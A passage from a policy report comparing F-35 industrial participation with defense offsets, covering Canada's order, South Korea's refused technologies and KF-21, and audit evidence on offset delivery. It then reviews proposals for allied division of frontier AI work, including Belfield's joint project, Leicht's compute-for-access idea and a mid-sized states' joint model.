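The production agreement does not tie a partner's contracts to its orders. It runs until December 2051 and lists only "estimated" purchases, which the partners have changed before, as a decision of the JSF Executive Steering Board (2008) shows. Canada could buy 16 aircraft and remain a partner, and under the best-value rule, a supplier that performs well can expect to keep its work.

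Leaving the partnership would be different from cutting the order. The government has long described F-35 contracts as open only to participants, according to Design Engineering's *Canada invests US$70M in F-35 development*. McGuinty said in late 2025 that it would be "very difficult, if not impossible" for Canadian firms to take part from outside the partnership. He was warning about withdrawal, but people often cite the danger to existing jobs as a reason not to cut the order.

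If Canada cut its order by 72 aircraft, to 16, Canadian firms would directly lose only C$230 million to C$260 million of parts orders, and nothing if other countries bought those aircraft instead. The larger risk is political. Canada would be buying 0.5 percent of the fleet while making about 3 percent of each aircraft, so other partners would have good reason to ask for some of that work when contracts came up for renewal. Italian auditors have already blamed a smaller order for some of Italy's missing contracts. Army Recognition also reports that Trump warned of "serious consequences" if Canada moved away from the F-35, and said Canada should not take its access to the American defense industry for granted.

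Moving established work would still be slow. Replacing Turkey's suppliers took more than two years, and the program is now short of parts. New work is easier to withhold. In November 2024 Canada chose L3Harris, which has a plant at Mirabel in Quebec, to study a depot that would repair and upgrade F-35 airframes. A fleet of 16 would give such a depot much less to do, unless other countries sent their aircraft there.

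Canada's bargaining position is strong as long as the order for 72 aircraft is open and Saab is bidding for it. Canada keeps the benefits of past contracts whatever it decides, so only future work gives it a reason to stay with the F-35.

### The fear of a cutoff

The dispute is about American reliability as well as jobs. After the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing for Ukraine in March 2025, people in Canada and Europe began to ask whether Washington could also withhold support for an ally's F-35s. Portugal's defense minister, Nuno Melo, said that month that the choice of a new fighter had to take American unpredictability into account. Much of the public debate was about a "kill switch", a hidden means of disabling the aircraft remotely.

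The Pentagon's F-35 program office denied that the aircraft has a kill switch, and Lockheed Martin said it delivers all the infrastructure and data customers need to sustain their aircraft. No public evidence contradicts the denial, but Washington could weaken Canada's fleet without a kill switch. It controls the aircraft's software and the shared stock of spare parts, and Canada prepares its mission data at a shared laboratory on an American base. If the United States withheld all this, Canada's F-35s could still take off the next day, but over the following months fewer of them would be fit to fly, and their information about enemy radars and missiles would go out of date.

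Such a step would frighten every other F-35 customer, and that gives Washington a strong reason not to take it. Partners also have some influence as a group. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a Canadian official stressed the power of their "collective voice" with industry on the program's committees, but the official was talking about cost and readiness, and the committees do not decide American export policy. The earlier dispute over logistics data gave partners control over what their aircraft send out, but that control does not secure what they need to receive.

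The Gripen would reduce this dependence but not end it. Sweden makes no fighter engines of its own, and the Gripen E uses an American one, so Washington could hold up engines and parts, as it has with Turkey's KAAN. Giving up American aircraft also has military drawbacks. In the opinion piece *Tomorrow, the Gripen Changes*, Narayan (2026) advises the Netherlands to keep its American fighters, arguing that replacing them would create more military risk than it would remove.

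The risk of a cutoff makes F-35 work worth less to Canada, because a quarrel that stopped the spare parts would probably stop the contracts too. Suppose the government's C$425 million a year arrives for 25 years, a total of C$10.6 billion, and a fifth of it, C$2.1 billion, is net gain. Suppose also that a cutoff would destroy C$20 billion of the fleet's value to Canada and end the work. A 5 percent chance of a cutoff would then mean an expected loss of C$1.1 billion, about half the net gain. At 10 percent, the expected loss would be slightly larger than the whole gain. Lockheed Martin could answer Joly's complaint by finding more work for Canadian firms, but it cannot guarantee how a future American president will treat Canada.

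## South Korea and the wider trade in offsets

Canada gave up the usual right to demand an offset when it became an F-35 partner. South Korea never joined the partnership, so it could ask for an offset when it bought the aircraft. It asked for technology to help build its own fighter, then called the KF-X and now the KF-21. The United States refused to share the technologies South Korea wanted most, and Korean firms developed their own.

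### What South Korea asked for

吳 (2026), in *25年磨一劍！韓國「紫鷹」正式入列 首架自製量產KF-21交付*, traces the KF-21 program to 2001, when President Kim Dae-jung proposed a national fighter. Official studies disagreed for more than a decade about whether it was worth the cost. South Korea already had some of the necessary skills, because its firms had built American F-16s under license and developed a supersonic trainer, the T-50, with Lockheed Martin.

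While it was still debating the KF-X, South Korea held a competition to buy advanced fighters from abroad. In September 2013 a procurement committee rejected Boeing's F-15SE, the only aircraft within budget, largely because the air force wanted stealth. The government then chose the F-35 without a second competition and ordered 40 for about 7.3 trillion won (roughly $7 billion). Like Australia in 2002, it had to discuss industrial benefits with a seller that no longer faced a rival.

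The government hoped the purchase would bring a military communications satellite and 25 technologies for the KF-X. In 2015 Lockheed Martin threatened to default on the satellite and US agencies mediated, according to *Defense Industry Offsets* (Hobbs, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at Virginia Tech. The satellite was delayed, and SpaceX launched it from Florida in 2020. The technologies were harder to secure because Lockheed Martin could not transfer them without US export licenses.

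### The four refused technologies

In April 2015 the US government refused licenses for four of the 25. South Korea's procurement agency did not disclose the refusal until September, and opposition politicians asked why the government had signed for the F-35 without a firm commitment. In October the defense minister, Han Min-koo, asked his American counterpart, Ashton Carter, to reconsider, but Carter declined. The US government later cleared most of the other 21.

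The refusal covered the know-how for making four systems work with the rest of the aircraft. The table shows what each system does and who developed the Korean version.

| System | Purpose | Main Korean developer |
|---|---|---|
| Active electronically scanned array radar | Steers its beam without moving the antenna, so it can track many targets at once | Agency for Defense Development and Hanwha Systems |
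| Infrared search and track | Finds aircraft by their heat, without giving off a signal | Hanwha Systems |
| Electro-optical targeting pod | Identifies and aims at targets with cameras and a laser | Hanwha Systems |
| Radio-frequency jammer | Sends signals that confuse enemy radars | LIG Nex1 |

The offset covered 21 of 25 technologies, or 84 percent, but that count overstates its success because the four missing technologies are ones that let a fighter find its targets and survive.

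South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, a state research body, had already worked on this kind of radar for about a decade. In 2016 it chose Hanwha to build one, and it showed a prototype in August 2020. Korean engineers also bought help from countries with fewer objections. Elta, an Israeli company, helped test the radar, and Italy's Leonardo helped with the infrared sensor. The radar's development budget was roughly 360 billion won, less than 5 percent of the cost of developing the whole aircraft. South Korea therefore spent time and money working around the refusal, but not enough of either to threaten the program.

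### The KF-21 in late 2026

Full development started in December 2015, eight months after the American refusal, with Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) as the main contractor. The first prototype flew on July 19, 2022. According to 吳, six prototypes made about 1,600 test flights in roughly 42 months without a serious accident. The Korea Times' *Korea's KF-21 fighter jet passes gov't-led flight safety evaluation* (2026) reported that the aircraft received its airworthiness certificate on June 15, 2026.

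On September 22 South Korea's air force received its first production KF-21 fighter, which flew from the KAI factory to its base at Yecheon (Jung, 2026, *1st mass-produced KF-21 delivered to Air Force*). South Korea plans to have up to 120, according to El Español's *Corea del Sur incorpora su primer caza KF-21* (2026). The first 40 are mainly for air-to-air combat. The KF-21 is less stealthy than the F-35 because it carries its weapons outside the fuselage, but it is much further along in development than Turkey's KAAN.

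The Korean-made sensors have also become a selling point. *Domestic tech gives Seoul control over KF-21 exports, says GlobalData* (Singsit, 2026) reports an analysis arguing that control of key systems could help exports by making South Korea less dependent on other governments' approval. If Washington had licensed the four technologies, it could have attached conditions to every later sale. But Washington can still block an export because the KF-21's engine, the General Electric F414, is an American design that Hanwha makes under license.

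In July 2026 South Korea was discussing sales of more than 200 KF-21s in total with Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates, the Philippines and Malaysia, according to 星島日報's *韓國KF-21獵鷹戰機出口看好，獲印尼、阿聯酋等四國洽購* (2026). Sales discussed on that scale often shrink, and Indonesia's history with the program is a reason for caution. Indonesia joined as a development partner and agreed to pay 20 percent of the cost, about 1.6 trillion won, in return for technology and local production. It fell behind on its payments before South Korea's promise of work could be tested, and the two governments cut its contribution to 600 billion won. On June 29, 2026, Indonesia confirmed that it would buy the aircraft directly instead of co-producing it (Satam, 2026, *Indonesia Won't Produce the KF-21 Locally*). Its officials were also considering other fighters, according to *Indonesia drops KF-21 co-production plans, eying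 stock warplanes instead* (Chavez, 2026).

### An offset that made building easier

South Korea bought the F-35 and also built its own fighter, the KF-21, and the United States did not ask it to choose between them. The offset therefore cannot have compensated South Korea for forgoing a national program.

The compensation test suggests that an offset like this can work against restraint. Technology that makes a national program cheaper reduces S, the cost saved by joining, the next time the state has to choose. In the invented example that introduced the test, S was $8 billion, and it would fall to $5 billion if technology from an earlier purchase cut the cost of the national program by $3 billion. A state that valued its own program at $6 billion would buy abroad before the transfer but build at home after it, unless the seller added work worth more than $1 billion.

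The F-35 offset probably did not determine whether South Korea would build its own fighter, since it went ahead even after losing the four technologies it most wanted. The 21 other technologies may have saved its engineers some time. A seller that wants a customer to stay dependent still has good reason to offer parts contracts or unrelated investment and to withhold the knowledge needed to design a complete weapon.

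### The size of the trade

About 80 countries have laws or official policies that require offsets, and perhaps 50 more expect them informally, according to Hobbs. US firms must report offset agreements worth more than $5 million to the Commerce Department, which publishes totals but keeps each firm's figures confidential. The table is based on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade Twenty-First Study* (2016), which has data through 2015. The 2014 split between direct and indirect offsets comes from the *Twentieth Study* (2016). The Bureau has since issued seven more annual reports, the latest on its list dated May 2024.

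| | 2014 | 2015 | 1993–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New offset agreements | 45 | 38 | 1,050 |
| Arms contracts with offsets ($ billion) | 12.9 | 8.1 | 180.7 |
| Offsets promised ($ billion) | 7.6 | 3.1 | 110.9 |
| Offsets as share of contract price (%) | 58.8 | 38.9 | 61.4 |
| Direct share of completed offset work (%) | 26.0 | 41.8 | 39.5 |
| Indirect share (%) | 73.8 | 52.4 | 58.6 |

The direct and indirect shares do not add up to 100 percent because firms left some transactions unclassified. A few large contracts can change a year's average sharply. Promised offsets were 125 percent of the contract price in 2003 and 40 percent in 2012. European buyers have historically demanded the most. From 1993 to 1997, their offsets averaged 88 percent of the sale, compared with 29 percent in the rest of the world, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

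These percentages refer to credit, which a buyer's multipliers can inflate. Over the 23 years, firms earned $88.8 billion of credit for activity worth $75.6 billion. At that ratio, an average promise of 61 cents per dollar of arms sales required about 52 cents of activity. Purchases, in which the seller buys goods from the customer's country or finds someone else to buy them, were the largest category, at 39 percent of that activity. Local firms get orders from these purchases but rarely learn anything new from them.

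Hobbs cites a lower worldwide estimate of 30 to 40 percent of the total value of the arms trade. The two figures are compatible because the Bureau's percentage excludes sales without offsets.

### What Washington forbids and what it has done

US law forbids any federal agency to encourage offsets or to commit American firms to them. The policy grew out of a 1975 deal in which the Pentagon guaranteed the offset on Switzerland's purchase of F-5 fighters. A subcontractor went bankrupt, the firms fell behind, and the Pentagon had to buy Swiss goods itself and urge other agencies to do the same. In 1978 the deputy defense secretary, Charles Duncan, ordered the department not to make such agreements unless an important national security interest left no alternative.

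Congress wrote the ban into law in 1992, with a clause under which "the President may approve an exception to the policy" on the advice of the National Security Council. Hobbs found that the Commerce Department's annual reports have omitted this clause since 2008, and that many officials and scholars believe there are no exceptions.

The Pentagon became involved in at least two offset deals in the 1980s. In 1984 it signed an offset agreement with the Netherlands so that Raytheon could sell the country Patriot air defense batteries. In 1989 South Korea was choosing between the F-16 and the F/A-18. Because both bidders were American, it raised its offset demand from 30 percent of the contract price to 60 percent. The Pentagon's arms sales agency wrote to both companies that it would not support a sale with an offset above the 30 percent the two governments had discussed.

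Hobbs counts the letter to the two companies as government advocacy for American firms. Unlike the Patriot agreement, though, the letter limited what the buyer could get. The mediation over South Korea's satellite fell somewhere in between, because it protected both the buyer's promised benefit and an American company's sale.

Hobbs used documents and interviews to examine sales of fighters and other arms to the United Arab Emirates, Poland and India since 1992, and graded the strength of the evidence that Washington had encouraged offsets. The evidence was strongest for Poland, which bought F-16s in 2003, and weakest for the Emirates. Hobbs argues that presidents are most likely to allow such encouragement when a foreign company might win the sale and the buyer is an important security partner. The three cases show that the ban is not absolute, but because they were chosen for close study,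 they cannot establish how often this happens.

Congress has also restricted how firms meet their obligations. After Finland bought 64 F/A-18s, Northrop subsidized the sale of Finnish papermaking machines in the United States to earn offset credit. Beloit, a Wisconsin company that made similar machines, had to cut its prices to compete. In 1994 Congress banned American firms from paying other Americans to help them meet offset obligations.

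### Promises checked against delivery

The best-known comparative work is by the economists Jurgen Brauer and Paul Dunne. In their collection *Arms Trade and Economic Development* (2004), specialists on countries including Brazil, India, Japan, Finland, Sweden and South Africa examined what each government had wanted from offsets and what it received. Brauer and Dunne concluded that arms generally cost more when bought with offsets, and that offsets created few lasting jobs and did little for the wider economy. With few exceptions, offsets also brought in little new technology, even for the arms industry. Their later review, *Arms Trade Offsets: What Do We Know?*, reached much the same view.

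Case studies of this kind can't show what a country's industry would have done without the offset, and governments keep most of the contracts secret. Brauer and Dunne also set a demanding test by asking whether offsets help a country's general development. An offset may fail that test and still teach one firm something useful about aircraft. But governments that claim benefits should have to prove them, and few have published the data needed to do so.

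India is an exception because its national auditor checked whether sellers had delivered the offsets they promised. The Comptroller and Auditor General's 2019 report covered 46 defense contracts signed between 2005 and March 2018, in which foreign sellers had promised offsets worth 664 billion rupees, then about $9.5 billion. The auditors compared the offsets due by the end of 2018 with what sellers said they had delivered and what the defense ministry had accepted.

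| | Billion rupees | Share of amount due (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Due by December 2018 | 192 | 100 |
| Claimed by sellers | 114 | 59 |
| Accepted by the ministry | 55 | 28 |

The chance that promised work arrives, p, was probably between 28 and 59 percent, even though India could fine sellers that fell short. The range is wide because the ministry was slow to process claims and had not rejected all the claims it had yet to accept. The auditors found no case of a foreign seller transferring high technology to Indian industry. In 2020 India dropped the offset requirement for purchases from foreign governments and from single bidders. Officials said sellers had been adding the cost of offsets to their prices.

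Even when a supplier meets its offset target, the buyer may gain less than the target suggests. In the 1980s Boeing promised Britain offsets worth 130 percent of the price of its early-warning radar aircraft, and delivered them. Stephen Martin and Keith Hartley surveyed the British firms involved and estimated that only about a quarter to a half of the work was new, and that the firms would have won the rest anyway. On that estimate, Britain received new work worth between 33 and 65 percent of the price, and the net gain was smaller still.

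### Price premiums and corruption

To estimate the price of offsets, studies have to compare what a buyer paid with what the arms alone would have cost, which sellers rarely reveal. RAND's 34 percent premium for the F-16 was for co-production, which duplicates factories, so it is probably higher than the premium for an ordinary offset. The Belgian economist Wally Struys estimated that offsets added 20 to 30 percent to the cost of Belgium's arms purchases. Several economists cited in Hobbs's literature review think a combined package often costs more than buying the arms and the offset projects separately.

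When a foreign government buys arms through the Pentagon with its own money, American procurement rules let the Pentagon bill it for the seller's offset costs and pass the money to the company. A 1995 rule let firms recover all the costs of carrying out an offset agreement, and a 2018 rule made clear that this includes indirect offsets. South Korea bought its F-35s through the Pentagon. A buyer can therefore end up paying for its own compensation. The offset is then worth having only if the seller can provide something the buyer could not have bought for the same money.

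Offsets also create opportunities for corruption because they are complicated and secret, and often involve small local firms that an official or politician may own. In 2010 the campaign group Transparency International described how an offset can influence whether a country buys a weapon and which bidder it chooses, or repay officials afterward through contracts to their associates. The group did not measure how often offsets involve bribery.

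In Austria, years of investigation did not settle the question. The country bought Eurofighters in 2003 with a promised offset of about €4 billion, twice the price of the aircraft. Prosecutors in Munich later traced more than €100 million from the manufacturer's side through shell companies set up in connection with the offset. In 2018 Airbus paid €81.25 million to end the German case. The prosecutors said they had found no proof of bribery, but nobody could explain what much of the money had been for.

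Hobbs argues that offsets are no more inherently corrupt than other rules that favor local production, such as the Buy American Act. U.S. law also bars American firms from bribing foreign officials. The comparison is fair in principle, but a public rule that sets a minimum share of domestic parts is easier for outsiders to check than a confidential list of projects with negotiated values.

### Where offsets helped build an industry

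South Korea is the strongest case for offsets, mainly because of what it did before the F-35. In 1991 it ordered 120 F-16s and had Korean workers assemble or build all but the first 12. The American manufacturer's offset included help with the early design of a Korean jet trainer, which became the T-50. When full development began in 1997, the Korean government paid about 70 percent of the cost, Korean industry 17 percent and Lockheed Martin 13 percent. The trainer first flew in 2002. South Korea has since exported more than 100 aircraft from the T-50 family, including armed versions to the Philippines and Poland.

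Brazil's Embraer is the other common example. The government founded the company in 1969, two decades after opening an engineering institute to train aircraft designers. When Brazil bought F-5 fighters in the 1970s, Northrop taught Embraer to make tail fins and other parts using metal-bonding methods that were new to the company. Embraer then developed the AMX attack aircraft with Italy and applied what it had learned to the regional airliners it sells around the world. Hobbs lists Embraer and Italy's Alenia Aermacchi among the firms that gained enough expertise through offsets to compete with established manufacturers.

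These buyers already knew what they wanted to build. South Korea asked for help with a particular trainer aircraft and Brazil with particular manufacturing methods, and in each country a company was ready to use the knowledge in its next product. India, by contrast, let each seller choose from a long list of eligible activities, and most chose the cheapest. South Korea and Brazil also spent far more of their own money than the offsets were worth, and their air forces bought the resulting planes.

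A plan and a national company are not enough, however. Indonesia had both in 1986, when it bought F-16s and received parts work for IPTN, its state aircraft maker. IPTN later designed a regional airliner, which flew in 1995. But the project depended on government money, and during the Asian financial crisis Indonesia agreed with the International Monetary Fund to stop funding it. The successful cases may therefore owe more to decades of steady funding than to anything a foreign seller provided. South Korea might have developed a trainer without the F-16 offset, though probably later and at greater cost.

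### How an offset differs from a work share

An offset agreement normally specifies the percentage of the sale to be offset, the form of compensation and the duration, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011). The seller's obligation ends once it has earned its credit, which can happen early if it buys enough goods in one year. F-35 work has no such limit, and a competitive supplier can keep it for decades.

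An offset is easier to enforce in principle because it sets an amount and usually carries penalties, whereas an F-35 partner has no amount to enforce. But India's experience suggests that penalties do not guarantee delivery. They also do not help when a third party prevents delivery, since South Korea, for example, could not fine the US government for refusing an export license.

The seller's need for the work matters more than the end date or the penalties. Lockheed Martin cannot deliver an F-35 without its tail, so it has to keep buying tails, and replacing an established supplier takes time, as the removal of the Turkish firms showed. By contrast, no aircraft depended on Finland's papermaking machines. If the seller needs the work done, p is high even without a penalty clause, but a seller that does the work only to win a sale has good reason to do the minimum and stop.

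The United States now needs more of this work from its allies than it used to. Its 2026 defense strategy encourages the Pentagon to use foreign partners to share costs and make up for shortages in American industry, according to GAO's *International Agreements* (2026). From fiscal year 2021 through 2025, the military services made 303 arrangements with foreign partners to develop, produce or test equipment, with combined contributions of $64 billion. The yearly number fell from a peak of 73 in 2022 to 58 in 2025. Officials blamed the drop partly on staff shortages and slow approvals. The Pentagon also changed how it applied its cost-sharing rules without promptly telling the services, so they had to renegotiate several arrangements, and some partners left.

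## Proposals to divide frontier AI work among allies

The United States depends on its allies for AI as well as for weapons. The American company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Several writers want to turn this dependence into an agreed division of work. The proposal most like the F-35 program is a joint project led by the US government. Allies could instead provide data centers in exchange for access to American models, or build a frontier model together without the United States.

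### What a frontier model requires

A developer needs compute (the specialized chips and data centers used to train and run AI models) and the electricity to power it. Researchers gather data, design the model and run many experiments to find what works. They train the model on a huge body of text and other material, then train it further to make it more useful, and test it for errors and dangerous abilities. Deployment, or running the finished model for users, takes more chips and power.

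Training costs the same however many people later use the model, while the cost of running it grows with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, compares training to writing a book and use to printing copies. A firm that makes F-35 tails gets an order for every aircraft, but a developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost. Repeat orders therefore go mostly to suppliers of chips, electricity and data center space.

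*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) and *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) both list what allies could contribute. The table combines their lists and adds testing, which Britain does regularly, according to *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026).

| Part of production | Allies with a strong position |
|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan |
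| Manufacture of advanced chips | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea |
| Electricity and data center sites | Canada, Australia, France, the Nordic countries, Spain, Portugal |
| Researchers | Britain, Canada |
| Testing | Britain |
| Public money and industrial customers | European Union, Japan, South Korea |

No ally has a company at the frontier. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who now work for American companies, so it measures how many researchers these countries might attract, not how many they have.

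### Belfield's allied project

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, expected frontier AI to become too expensive for almost any company. He cited an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, cost about $41 million to train. If past trends continued, a training run would cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the cluster of chips for it would cost about ten times as much. Only the largest technology companies, a national government, or the United States and its allies together would then be able to afford it.

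Belfield ranked the three options on seven qualities. The allied project came first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race with rivals, and resistance to misuse. It came second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgments, and the paper presents them as a contribution to an open debate.

The United States would gain money, scarce resources and more scrutiny of risky decisions. The financial argument has weakened since 2024. Belfield thought spending hundreds of billions of dollars on one cluster and training run would mean "betting the company", but Abecassis and colleagues report that American companies were expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. The resource argument is still strong, because TSMC plans to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan and no American company makes a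 substitute for ASML's best machines.

### The F-35 as a template

Belfield preferred the F-35 to CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a model because frontier AI has military uses and the members would have to keep rivals out. As in the F-35 program, a lead private contractor would work with subcontractors from the participating countries. The contractors would include chip designers, chipmakers, cloud companies and existing AI developers. The US government would bring them together, secure land, permits and energy, and run security. Likely members include Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia.

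Belfield's analogy includes the F-35's three levels of partnership, which Belfield says reflected how much each ally paid, how much technology it received, whether its firms could bid for subcontracts, and how early it got the aircraft. In fact, firms from all the partner countries could compete for work, whatever their government's level. Belfield does not set payments or percentages of work for the AI project, so an ally could not yet calculate what its firms would gain. The paper's list of F-35 partners also omits Italy and Turkey, and Turkey's removal from the program is the clearest warning to a prospective member.

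The US government would probably make the final decisions. Belfield considered unanimity, majority voting and votes weighted by payment, but each could produce deadlock or let the allies outvote the United States. Allies would negotiate terms before joining, and the project would then notify or consult them. Britain had more formal influence in the F-35 program, where it held a quarter of the votes on design and development.

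An unhappy ally could still withdraw, but it would leave behind the clusters it had helped pay for, which would be in the United States. A supplier of chips or chipmaking machines could do more damage by leaving than a country that had contributed only money. Belfield suggests that allies could also threaten to start their own project, but doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American military protection.

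### The $400 billion comparison

Belfield puts the F-35's initial research and development cost at $400 billion and compares it with the cost of building and operating a cluster for a training run of the size expected around 2030. The F-35 figure is roughly ten times too high, since GAO estimated development at $40.5 billion in 2004. Development costs rose later, but $400 billion is close to the $398 billion the Pentagon expected to spend on both developing the aircraft and buying its entire American fleet.

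Allies would have to risk more money up front on an AI project than on the F-35. F-35 buyers pay for most of their aircraft over decades and can reduce their orders, as Italy did. Members of an AI project would have to pay for a cluster before they had a model to use. By 2003, the F-35 partners had pledged 13.7 percent of the development cost, about $4.5 billion. The same share of a $400 billion AI project would be about $55 billion.

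### Five phases and the end of separate projects

The project would start small and grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on funding, contractors and a location. They commit to buying the next generation of AI chips, because other customers will already have ordered the current one.
2. The project builds a cluster, trains and tests a frontier model, and gives the members access.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the members pay for a larger cluster and a new model. They face the same decision again every one or two years.
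4. The remaining private and national frontier projects join.
5. The project becomes a place for monitoring and verification agreements with rivals such as China, which would not be members.

The project could give members access by running the model centrally and letting users in each country connect to it. It could instead send the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and run it locally. The second method would protect an ally better, because the ally could keep running its copy even if Washington withheld the next model.

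The fourth phase comes closest to asking allies to give up their own frontier models. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the joint project first, and perhaps to no one else for a set period. The project would later sell or transfer its used chips to licensed organizations in member countries. Developers outside the project could still train smaller models or build on the joint one. Belfield would not ban separate projects, but an ally without its own source of advanced chips would lose the means to build a frontier model.

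Such a rule would go well beyond the F-35 partnership. Britain and Italy kept building the Eurofighter while they were partners, and Turkey started its own fighter. Belfield's rule would also apply to American companies and could reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. Belfield acknowledges that this would concentrate power and might discourage different approaches to building AI.

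In return for its money and resources, an ally would receive older chips, consultation, some work for its firms and access to the joint model. Of these, only access to the model would clearly replace what the ally had given up.

### Compute in exchange for access

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, prefers a division of labor without a joint project. American companies would build the models, and allies would supply chipmaking equipment, data centers and advanced manufacturing. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that allies are too far behind in capital, chips and energy to catch up, and that trying would use up money and time they need to secure imports.

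Allies may not be able to rely on ordinary purchases, however. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects access to the best models to become scarce. Developers will restrict dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave its Mythos model to only a few companies because the model was so good at finding software flaws. Unlike ordinary software, AI models also take up more chips with every additional user, and developers may serve American customers first. Washington may also use access to bargain over unrelated matters.

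Under the proposed solution, an ally would offer an American company a data center site with quick permits and cheap power. In return, the company would guarantee "assured access", meaning that the ally could keep using the company's models on stated terms. In a June 2026 interview with Reed for 80,000 Hours, Leicht said these terms should at least match those in the American commercial market. A large data center normally takes 18 to 24 months to build, so an ally that could provide a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years would have something valuable to offer.

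If the company broke its promise, the ally could cut off the subsidized power and leave the company's data center idle. If Washington blocked access, the company would have a reason to lobby for an exception. Kapstein describes the reverse with the F-35, where contracts gave allied firms a reason to lobby their own governments for an American aircraft.

Leicht would rather rely on contracts with companies than on agreements with the US government. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States ran into trouble in December 2025 when American negotiators brought in food safety standards. But companies can also be unreliable partners. OpenAI backed away from part of its planned data center investment in Britain, citing energy prices and copyright rules. At the time of the interview, Leicht knew of no data center deal that included the proposed guarantee.

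The guarantee would not cover models that Washington reserves for its own agencies or for a few trusted companies. Allies would have to meet American security standards to get those models. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

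Leicht argued that this did not violate equal access because Americans lost Fable 5 as well. The outcome was equal, but the order targeted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, Americans could have kept the models while allies lost them, which the guarantee is meant to prevent.

Allies would need sources of bargaining power besides data centers. Leicht recommends holding bottlenecks, or supplies that American companies cannot easily replace, such as ASML's machines and Korean memory chips. Later bottlenecks might include factories that make robots or the medicines that AI helps to discover. Chatham House similarly advises countries to concentrate on one or two specialties and trade them for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute.

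An ally in this arrangement receives access and investment, and no contract term forbids it from building its own model. Leicht advises allies against trying to reach the frontier, but sees some value in companies a little behind it, such as France's Mistral. If the United States cut off access, European governments could fall back on Mistral's models.

### National champions in the American export program

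The US government's offer to allies is narrower. Its AI export program, which began with a plan published in July 2025, supports groups of companies that sell a complete package of chips, data centers, models, security and applications. In February 2026, the White House announced that a "National Champions Initiative" would include partner countries' leading AI companies in these packages (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*).

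The American AI Exports Program leaves the main work with American firms. At least 51 percent of a package's hardware value should be American, and its models should come from companies with majority American ownership and control, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). A foreign champion can be the lead supplier of hardware, infrastructure or models only in its home country, and only with an exemption from the US Commerce Department. Mistral, for example, could supply the model in a package for France. The department had received 78 applications from groups of companies by July 2026.

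Mistral's exemption would be a much smaller opportunity than a share of the F-35. British firms make parts for every F-35, whoever buys it, but the exemption would cover only a market where Mistral already sells. Foreign companies could also take smaller roles in packages for other countries, and European firms including Nokia, SAP and Siemens showed interest. Those roles might bring more exports than the exemption would.

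The program does not ask allies to give up their own models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told governments to adopt the best available technology "while your national champions work to develop their own", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*. He also urged them not to aim for full self-sufficiency. GPPi warns that Washington could later refuse restricted chips or models to countries that do not buy the rest of the American package. Such a refusal would make it harder for an ally to develop its own model, even though it would not formally forbid the ally from doing so.

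Scott and Pan, writing for the Atlantic Council, found that allies remained skeptical of American intentions. They recommend packages that combine American and allied technology, partly because the United States is weak in chip manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory, critical minerals and open-source models. Allied firms would then supply parts of the package that American companies need, not just local versions of what those companies already make.

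### A joint model without the United States

Mid-sized states could also build a frontier model together, as Britain, Italy and Japan are doing with a fighter jet. Abecassis and colleagues proposed this in a November 2025 memo whose lead drafter was Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They argue that no mid-sized state can afford to stay at the frontier alone, but a group could share the fixed cost of training. Each member could then run the model on its own computers.

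The partnership would have a few central research sites and spread its computing among the members. Governments would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and could receive rights to the model in proportion to their contributions. They would supervise appointed leaders who could act quickly. National AI companies could adapt the shared model and build applications on it. A member could still run its own frontier project, but would have fewer chips and researchers for it. Unlike an ally in Belfield's project, a member would help govern the model that replaced its own.

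Some of the compute already exists. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The memo projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections are based on past growth continuing at 2.4 times a year for training costs and 1.9 times for cluster costs.

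The projections understate the cost of staying at the frontier because they cover one training run and one cluster, while a leading company may undertake several such projects a year. The memo's notes also cite a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that a training run would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times the memo's own figure of $1.1 billion. The memo argues that the partnership need not match American spending, because it could concentrate on new methods and reliability. The memo cites Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to frontier performance for less money.

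### Leicht's $500 billion estimate

Leicht's budget is much larger because it covers a whole organization for four years, including experiments and the AI agents that would do much of its programming. Leicht thinks that a new method might reduce the need for compute, but that American companies, which have more chips and researchers, would probably find it first.

| Component | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
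|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and requisitioned compute | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

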